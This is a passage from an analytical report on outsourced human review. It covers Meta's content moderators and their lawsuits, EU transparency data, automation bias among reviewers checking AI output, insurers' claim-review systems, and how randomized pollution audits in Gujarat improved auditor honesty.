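None of this evidence compares outsourced moderators with in-house ones doing the same work, so it doesn't measure the effect of outsourcing itself. The closest comparison comes from one moderator, Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL. He spent his first year in Facebook's Dublin building, where he handled 60 to 80 tickets a day and could ask Facebook's specialists for help. CPL then moved him to a building two miles away and raised his target to 350. His new supervisors did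 not know the region's slurs or terrorist groups, and he said the quality of the work fell.

CPL employed Zaicev in both buildings, so a change of employer cannot explain the decline. His workload increased and he lost access to people who knew the subject. A platform could pay a vendor to provide light workloads and expert help, or deny both to its own employees. Outsourcing makes heavy workloads without expert help more likely when the platform chooses vendors on price and measures speed and agreement, for the reasons economists give about rewarding only what is easy to count.

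### What do the EU's transparency reports show?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language and what qualifications those people have. These platforms must also report indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate for their automated tools. The Act does not require an equivalent error rate for human moderators, so a platform with thousands of careless moderators could still meet these reporting requirements.

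Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows how Facebook divides content moderation between people and software. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU, not counting adverts and sales listings. Software removed 19.3 million of them, or 81%. Without spam, software's share falls to 66%, and it varies widely by type of content.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed by software |
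|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

People therefore still made most of the decisions to remove threats and bullying, where context matters most.

Meta's recent figures on mistakes look much better than Zuckerberg's estimate, but they are a share of all posts, the vast majority of which nobody ever questions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts all removals, right or wrong, at less than 1% of posts. If both figures were close to their upper limits, about one removal in ten would have been a mistake. The real proportion could be higher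 or lower, since Meta published only the limits.

Neither figure covers harmful posts that stayed up. Meta estimates those separately by having reviewers label a sample and calculating how often users see content that breaks the rules. Late in 2025, the estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the sample. If Meta is right, reviewers had previously missed about a third of the nudity they would have identified after the changes.

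Appeals are another way to find mistakes. Platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of 165 million internal appeals over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved (eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). People mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so these percentages exaggerate the error rate for ordinary decisions. They also combine the mistakes of vendors, employees and software.

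The reports are not very reliable. The first ones in the European Commission's standard format came out in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them with 630 million records of individual decisions that eight platforms had sent to an EU database. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier research cited in the paper found a more serious inconsistency. X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their records in the database did not describe the decisions as fully automated. A regulator cannot judge how well people review posts if a platform's reports and records conflict on whether a person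 was involved.

### Who paid for the harm to moderators?

Moderators spent their shifts watching beheadings, rapes and the torture of animals, and many later reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2018 a group of former moderators sued Facebook in California for psychological harm. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle for $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

More than 10,000 current and former American moderators could claim under the settlement. Each was to receive $1,000 for medical screening, and those with evidence of serious harm could receive up to $50,000. Facebook also promised that its vendors would provide better access to mental health coaching. The settlement averaged less than $5,200 per moderator before lawyers' fees, and the total was about one day of Facebook's profits in 2019.

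Because the case settled, no court decided whether Facebook was legally responsible for its vendors' staff. The moderators could reasonably have argued that Facebook retained control, since it wrote the rules, supplied the work and set the accuracy target. But Chandra said, "We don't drive the day-to-day activities of the reviewers", which is what a company would want to show a court if it were trying to avoid liability for a contractor.

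Courts in Kenya have come closer to deciding who is liable. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged that misleading job adverts had hidden the nature of the work, that he had received too little help with the trauma it caused, and that Sama had fired him for trying to form a union. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit* records that Sama denied the allegations, while Meta's lawyers said that it "was not and has never been his employer". Motaung's lawyers planned to argue that Sama was Meta's agent. Sama's staff worked in Facebook's internal systems, and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movements during working hours.

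More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023, after Sama gave up its Facebook contract and they lost their jobs. They said that the new vendor, Majorel, had refused to consider them because they had worked for Sama. That June, Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was their "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the moderators. The judge ordered the companies to keep paying the moderators until the full hearing and to provide proper medical and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling".

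This went further than vicarious liability, which makes a company liable for someone else's wrong. If Meta was the employer, it owed the moderators an employer's duties itself, regardless of its contract with Sama. But the ruling was interim, and a full trial could reverse it.

Mediation failed in October 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against a foreign company, and allowed both cases to continue. The judges left the lawfulness of the redundancies to the trial court, which might now find Meta liable. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* took the decision to mean that Meta can be held liable, which is true only in that sense. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling in Motaung's case, almost four years after he sued.

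Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a further lawsuit against Meta and Sama. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms, objecting that workers have to pursue a contractor rather than the company that benefits from their work (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

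The contractor may also be unable to pay. In April 2026 Sama, which had stopped moderating for Facebook three years earlier, announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). Such a company probably couldn't pay anything close to the $1.6 billion the moderators want, so if they win against Sama alone, they could end up with very little.

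### Can people harmed by a missed post sue?

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Congress was responding partly to a 1995 New York case about Prodigy, an online service. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards, although an earlier court had protected a rival service that did not moderate. Under these rulings, a platform could reduce its risk of liability by not moderating at all. A company faces the same problem when supervising a vendor more closely increases its liability.

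Section 230 solved that problem by protecting platforms whether they moderate or not, but it also protects those that moderate badly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man complained repeatedly about false posts that linked him to the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court held that he could not sue the company for taking too long to remove them. Section 230 has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property, and claimants sometimes get around it by suing over a platform's design instead of a particular post.

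The EU gives platforms less protection. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a platform is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user if it does not know about the content, or if it removes the content promptly once it knows. A sufficiently clear notice from a user counts as knowledge. If a moderator wrongly rejects such a notice, the platform can lose its protection, although the injured person must still prove a claim under national law. Under Article 8, platforms have no general duty to look for illegal content. They therefore have a much stronger legal reason to judge reported posts accurately than to look for unreported ones.

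Facebook's practice fits this pattern. Meta says people review every notice of illegal content that users submit under the DSA, except duplicates, for which it reuses the original decision. Users sent about 654,000 such notices in the first half of 2025, and about 19% led Facebook to remove or restrict something. Fear of liability may not be the only reason Meta uses people for this, since deciding whether a post is defamatory is harder than recognising spam.

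A case in Kenya may test what happens outside both systems. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel group during the war in Tigray. Other users called him a "snake", and about three weeks later a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son is suing Meta in Kenya's High Court with a Kenyan civil society group and a legal adviser at Amnesty International who was targeted by similar posts. They allege that Facebook's algorithms spread the hatred.

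*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court decided it could hear the case because Facebook was running a review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed it. Hiring reviewers in a country may therefore make a platform easier to sue there, which gives it a reason to hire them elsewhere. Meta told the court that Sama stopped the work three months after the filing. In November 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether the claimants could add new evidence.

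Better reviewers might not have saved the professor. Gathimba, writing in support of the case, argues that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing hateful posts because it wanted to protect its user engagement figures. If Facebook's policy was to leave a post up, a vendor that applied the policy perfectly would have left it up too.

### What reason does a platform have to pay for accuracy?

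Suppose a platform pays 1,000 outsourced moderators to review threats. Doubling their number would give each post twice as much review time, cost $30 million a year, and prevent $50 million of harm to the people the threats endanger. The extra review is worth the money, but it saves the platform nothing in damages if those people cannot sue.

If the platform is liable for harm to the moderators, and this costs $2,000 per moderator a year, the additional moderators cost $32 million instead of $30 million. Moderators deserve that compensation, and the liability gives the platform a good reason to look after them. But if the platform isn't liable for missed posts, it also makes careful human review slightly more expensive relative to careless review.

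Platforms have other reasons to moderate well, because users and advertisers would leave a site full of beheadings. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that moderation is "the ultimate brand-protection scheme". But a platform that mainly wants to protect its brand will care most about notorious posts in rich markets, and has much less reason to pay for Amharic speakers who might recognise a threat to a professor in Ethiopia.

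Regulators can give platforms a stronger incentive. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum would have been $4.2 billion on Facebook's 2019 revenue of $70.7 billion, or about 80 times the settlement with the American moderators. A regulator is unlikely to notice one missed threat, but it can punish a platform whose system for handling reports is poor. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) reports such an accusation, which Meta denies.

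Companies that outsource the review of AI outputs will probably have less legal protection than social media platforms. Section 230 protects platforms from liability for information that someone else provided. When a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, the developer's own system wrote the answer, so a court may well decide that Section 230 does not apply. The developer or deployer would then have a financial reason to pay for accurate review, a reason Facebook mostly lacked.

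### Are AI moderators better?

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on AI to enforce its rules. Meta (2026) said it would introduce the new systems once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and that people would still make the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police. Accenture is among the companies that have supplied Meta's moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

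Large language models have quickly replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its reason is quality.

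In Meta's latest tests, its AI systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. That is easy to believe, given how little time the people had, but the improvement is modest. If moderators are wrong 10% of the time, 13% fewer mistakes would lower the rate to 8.7%, which would still leave 261,000 mistakes in three million decisions a day.

The gains are much larger for some kinds of content. In early tests, Meta found that AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. An average can also hide cases where AI does worse. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If AI makes 16% fewer mistakes than people in the languages that account for 90% of posts, and 14% more in the rest, it still makes 13% fewer overall.

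Some Meta employees think this is happening. They told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down harmless posts. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* their complaint that "skeleton teams" remain, some with half their former staff, and that users find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. Employees who fear for their jobs may exaggerate, but Meta's average does not contradict them. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language without understanding it well. Error rates for each language would help settle the matter. The DSA requires accuracy figures by language for automated tools, but only for the EU's official languages, which do not include Amharic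 or Burmese.

The new systems may also repeat some of the old mistakes. The Decoder reports that Meta trains the models on human reviewers' past decisions. If hurried moderators consistently misjudged a certain kind of post, the models could learn to misjudge it too.

TikTok has also cut its human moderators. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of them in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok says it took down over 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and that automated tools made more than 97% of those removals. That percentage does not include harmful videos that the tools missed and nobody removed, which is where human moderators would have been most useful.

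Using AI instead of vendors spares people from watching the worst content, and it also means that fewer people will be able to sue a platform for harm from that work. A platform that uses its own AI can no longer say that a contractor made the decision, but in the United States this will seldom help someone harmed by a post the AI missed, because Section 230 protects the platform either way.

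## How often does a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

In experiments, trained professionals accept many of the wrong answers AI systems give them, and they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The catch rate varies with the task, the time available and how often the system is wrong. Outsourced reviewers often work under a quota, check a system that is usually right and have little reason to disagree with it, all of which make errors harder to catch.

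### Experiments with medical scans

Automation bias is easiest to measure when the right answers are already known. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

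The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which a hospital would not tolerate for long, and part of the drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion. But even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong, which is a poor result for people who are supposed to be the safeguard.

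Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable may do little to stop them from accepting its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after such a warning. This casts doubt on the approach of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness is enough and ask whether the Act should regulate the bias itself.

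An AI tool can mislead reviewers and still be worth using. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Suppression as a Strategy to Mitigate Artificial Intelligence Automation Bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments in knee scans, with and without an AI tool. The tool raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, reducing errors from 128 to 36 per 1,000 scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 16 of the 36, to automation bias, meaning that the tool had misled the clinician. A hospital could reasonably buy this tool but should not count on its clinicians to catch most of the tool's mistakes.

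### What happens when errors are rare?

In the mammogram experiment, radiologists received a wrong suggestion every few minutes. Most reviewers encounter errors far less often, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see.

People who review an AI system's output may miss more of its mistakes when those mistakes are rare. A study of radiologists, which did not involve AI, found a similar effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%.

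Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 answers, and a reviewer reads 45 answers an hour. The reviewer will see a dangerous dose about once every 28 eight-hour shifts. By then, the reviewer has approved thousands of correct answers in a row and has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too.

A better AI system can therefore lead its reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a developer cuts a system's errors from 500 to 50 in every 10,000 answers, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, as it did for the radiologists. The errors that reach users fall from 60 to 15, a fourfold reduction, when the developer might have expected a tenfold one.

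### Do people check language models any better?

A language model's wrong answers sound as fluent and confident as its right ones. This might worsen automation bias, although *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that tested the effect directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If they matched the others on the three cases with sound recommendations, they scored only about 62% on the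 three with errors.

The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training did not eliminate the problem, and few review vendors are likely to give their staff more than that.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants answered trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and could ask a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback. Both groups did better, but a wrong chatbot still lowered accuracy. The participants were members of the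 public solving puzzles, so a reviewer whose whole job is to find errors might do better, at least at first.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known field evidence comes from the American health insurer Cigna. The reviewers were Cigna's own doctors, and the software compared each claim with a list of approved tests for each diagnosis, so the case involved neither outsourcing nor modern AI. But it raises the question of whether a person who signs off a computer's result has reviewed it.

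In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. The system marked a claim for denial if the procedure did not match the diagnosis on Cigna's list, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

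Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals were unlikely to expose many mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, did appeal when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, a doctor at an outside review company read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

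Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, that PxDx speeds up the payment of valid claims, and that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on medical evidence. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Cigna's defence has some merit. If a policy never covers a particular test for a particular diagnosis, and the claim lists the correct diagnosis, a doctor has little to add. But many states require a doctor to review medical denials, and a review that adds nothing hardly seems to serve the purpose of that requirement.

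A reviewer who looks carefully may get into trouble for it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who checked files prepared by Cigna nurses in the Philippines. She found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed to be assessed for epilepsy. Day said her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes and told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

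### What have the courts said about PxDx?

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the PxDx algorithm. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because the health plans required a medical director to decide. He also thought that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

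Drozd had to assume at that stage that most of what the patients alleged was true, so he has not found that Cigna's doctors worked that fast. He also dismissed much of the case. None of the six patients had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, so they lost their claims for unpaid benefits. Three of them could not challenge PxDx at all, because Cigna's evidence showed that it had denied their claims in some other way. Patients seldom know how an insurer reached a decision, so they can easily sue over the wrong process.

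Another patient dropped out in August 2026, leaving two. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) gives no reason. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under its proposed timetable, the two sides would argue until March 2027 about whether the patients can represent everyone whose claims went through PxDx. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

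### EviCore and "the dial"

More than 100 insurers hire EviCore, a review vendor that Cigna has owned since 2018, to decide whether treatments that doctors request are medically necessary. Its decisions affect about 100 million Americans. A second investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum describes how EviCore uses people and software together.

EviCore's software estimates the chance that each request deserves approval. It can approve a request by itself, but requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can refuse them. Former employees said that EviCore could raise the threshold, which some of them called turning "the dial", when it wanted more refusals.

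For example, suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 100 score below 75% and 200 score between 75% and 95%. Doctors refuse 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the threshold is 75%, they see only the first group and refuse 40 requests. If it is 95%, they see both groups and refuse 60, so refusals rise by half even though the doctors judge each request the same way.

More human review can therefore mean more refusals, some of which may be right. But people check only the requests the software did not approve, and under some of its contracts, EviCore keeps part or all of what their refusals save the insurer. One former EviCore doctor said she had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty. That allows an average of at most four minutes per case, which is far longer than 1.2 seconds but still short for a complicated pregnancy.

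EviCore says it uses algorithms only to speed up approvals and bases its decisions solely on medical guidelines. It also says it keeps its reviewers separate from the teams that build the algorithms and negotiate contracts. In Arkansas it refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part, compared with about 7% for federal Medicare Advantage plans. That gap is weak evidence of poor work, because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures. An inspection in Connecticut is better evidence. The state found more than 77 violations in 196 files and fined EviCore $16,000, or roughly $200 per violation.

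It is also hard to sue EviCore. Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio, died of a cardiac arrest about three months after EviCore first refused to approve an examination of his heart arteries. Three of the four heart specialists ProPublica consulted thought the examination was appropriate. His daughter sued EviCore and the insurer, among others, but her lawyer later dropped both from the case. Cupp was insured through an employer, and federal law generally limits claims over such insurance to the cost of the treatment, which was about $3,500 in his case. An insurer that risks paying only what it should have paid anyway has little financial reason to buy more careful review.

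### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they mostly relied on people to do things that research suggests people cannot do well. Worse, he argued, a promise of human oversight can make a flawed system acceptable, because a government that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can say that a person makes the final decision. Both the government and the company that sold the algorithm can then blame that person. Green wanted agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

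Green's argument about governments applies at least as well to a company that buys human review from a vendor. The company can then claim human oversight on its website and has someone to blame for mistakes, both for less than it would cost to fix the system.

The usual reply is that people fail at oversight when companies set it up badly. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can create an illusion of control and even introduce new errors. They think its success depends on the reviewers' skills and motivation, the design of the system, and the time and responsibilities the organisation gives them. Several experiments suggest that design matters:

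- Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's advice in the cases where it was most likely to mislead would cut automation bias by about 42%.
- Kim and colleagues (2025), in an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations from a language model made them trust its right and wrong answers alike. Showing sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

Others propose changing how reviewers work. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin suggests that judges could write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, and that companies should train reviewers on cases where the AI fails. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) want reviewers to justify important decisions in their own words. These ideas are sensible, but they take time, and a vendor that earns 50 cents per answer will not adopt them unless the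 client pays. A client could limit the cost by asking reviewers to answer a random 5% of cases before they see the AI's answer.

Green's proposal and the reply to it are quite compatible. If good design, training and authority improve detection, a company should be able to show this with its own reviewers before it relies on them.

### How can a company or a court tell whether review is real?

The override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change, is usually the easiest figure to obtain, but it is of very little use by itself. Suppose two vendors each review 10,000 decisions and never change a correct one.

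| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Inaccurate AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers change | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 0 | 900 |

Both vendors report that their reviewers reject 1% of the AI's outputs, although one vendor's reviewers catch every error and the other's catch only a tenth. Nobody can tell from a rejection rate how well reviewers catch mistakes without also knowing how often the AI is wrong. Even a high rate isn't evidence of careful review, since reviewers who reject outputs at random can also have one.

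Planting errors is the best way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. If a company plants 100 errors and the reviewers catch 60, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. If it plants only 20 and they catch 12, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. The planted errors should come from the system's real past mistakes, and neither the reviewers nor their managers should know which cases are planted.

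The result also depends on how many errors the company plants. If it plants many for one week before an audit, reviewers will be unusually alert, like the radiologists in the session where half the mammograms showed cancer. It could plant very few, as Evans and colleagues did, to measure how reviewers normally perform. Or it could plant many all year, which would keep reviewers alert and probably help them catch real errors too. Planting 190 errors among 10,000 answers that contain ten real ones would raise the share of errors from 0.1% to about 2%. At 80 seconds per answer, reviewing the planted errors would take a little over four hours.

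A very short time per case can prove that a review was not real, because nobody can read a 200-word answer in two seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was real, since a reviewer can leave an answer on the screen for a minute while doing something else. The spread of times is more useful to a court than the average, because careful reviewers normally take longer over difficult cases. Fifty approvals logged within the same ten seconds are strong evidence that nobody read the answers.

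A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. A court could ask how often reviewers stopped the system or reported a fault in the past year, and what the company did next. If they never did either, the system may have worked perfectly, or the reviewers may have had no way to stop it. The company could find out which by planting a serious fault in a drill and timing how long the system takes to stop. It should also check whether the vendor earns less when its reviewers disagree with the AI, as the French retailer's vendor did.

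Finally, somebody needs to find out whether the reviewers are using AI themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of a small group of online freelancers had used a language model for a summarising task meant for people. Better and cheaper models have surely made this more tempting since then. If a reviewer pastes a chatbot's answer into the same chatbot and asks whether it is correct, the client is paying for the system to approve its own work. The chatbot can also write the justification that Kasneci and Kasneci want reviewers to give in their own words.

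Using AI for review can be acceptable, since a different model may well catch errors that a tired person would miss, as Meta's tests on content moderation suggest. But a vendor that charges for human review and supplies a second chatbot instead is not providing the service it sold. The client should know when a reviewer uses AI, and should test the reviewer and the tool together on real mistakes made by the original system.

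### Can the law demand what people cannot do?

Htin argues that regulators who require a task no human can reliably perform are in effect requiring people to breach their duty. Whoever happens to be reviewing when the AI fails then takes the blame, as in the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. Social workers who use software to assess the risk to a child are in an especially bad position, because people blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and the child is hurt, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

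In principle, negligence law should protect these reviewers, because a reviewer who took reasonable care is not negligent even if an error got through. Htin makes a related point with Learned Hand's formula. If a hospital buys an AI tool because it finds patterns that no radiologist can see, the burden of checking those patterns by eye is practically infinite, so failing to check them is not negligent.

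Hindsight, which Htin also discusses, can make a reviewer seem careless. After a patient has died, everyone in the courtroom knows which of 900 answers was wrong, so the error looks more obvious than it did to the reviewer. Results from tests with planted errors would help correct this impression. If careful colleagues with the same quota missed 40% of similar errors, one miss is weak evidence that this reviewer was careless.

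The same results could help the patient's case against the company that relied on the review. A company that knew its reviewers missed 40% of dangerous errors would struggle to justify describing them as its safeguard. Having no bad results to disclose might not protect a company that never tested its reviewers, because testing with planted errors takes a few hours of work and the patient could argue that any careful company would have done it.

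## Do outside testers and auditors report honestly on the companies that pay them?

Auditors often report what the client wants to hear when the client chooses and pays them and nobody repeats their measurements. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, where the same audit firms reported much more truthfully once those conditions changed. AI developers still choose their own outside evaluators. Some evaluators refuse payment, but all of them need the developer's permission to test a model before its release.

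### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly audit with the state regulator. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. An auditor can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and can lose its certificate for filing false reports.

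A factory could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

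The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They picked about half of the factories at random and left the rest under the old rules. Four things changed for the chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
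- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also visited factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of those factories over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

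Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, when the limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

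Honest audits changed the behaviour of the factories that polluted most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power, compared with fewer than 10% when a reading was just above the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

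The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can still invent readings. Re-checks are less effective if factories choose their own auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts business.

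The bonus began only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported at the chosen factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it started. That suggests the bonus helped, assuming nothing else changed at the same moment.

The bonus cannot be the whole explanation. Auditors at the chosen factories already reported higher readings in the first year, before anyone offered to pay for accuracy. The gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees, less than the roughly 26,000 rupees extra it cost an auditor to take and analyse real samples instead of making the numbers up. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

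The evidence that re-checks helped on their own is weaker. When engineers began visiting factories under the old rules, auditors became more accurate at those factories if one of their clients there had recently been re-checked. The data do not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the common pool.

In the experiment, nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported differently depending on which rules applied, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting better auditors. A company that wants honest reports therefore may not need to find unusually honest people.

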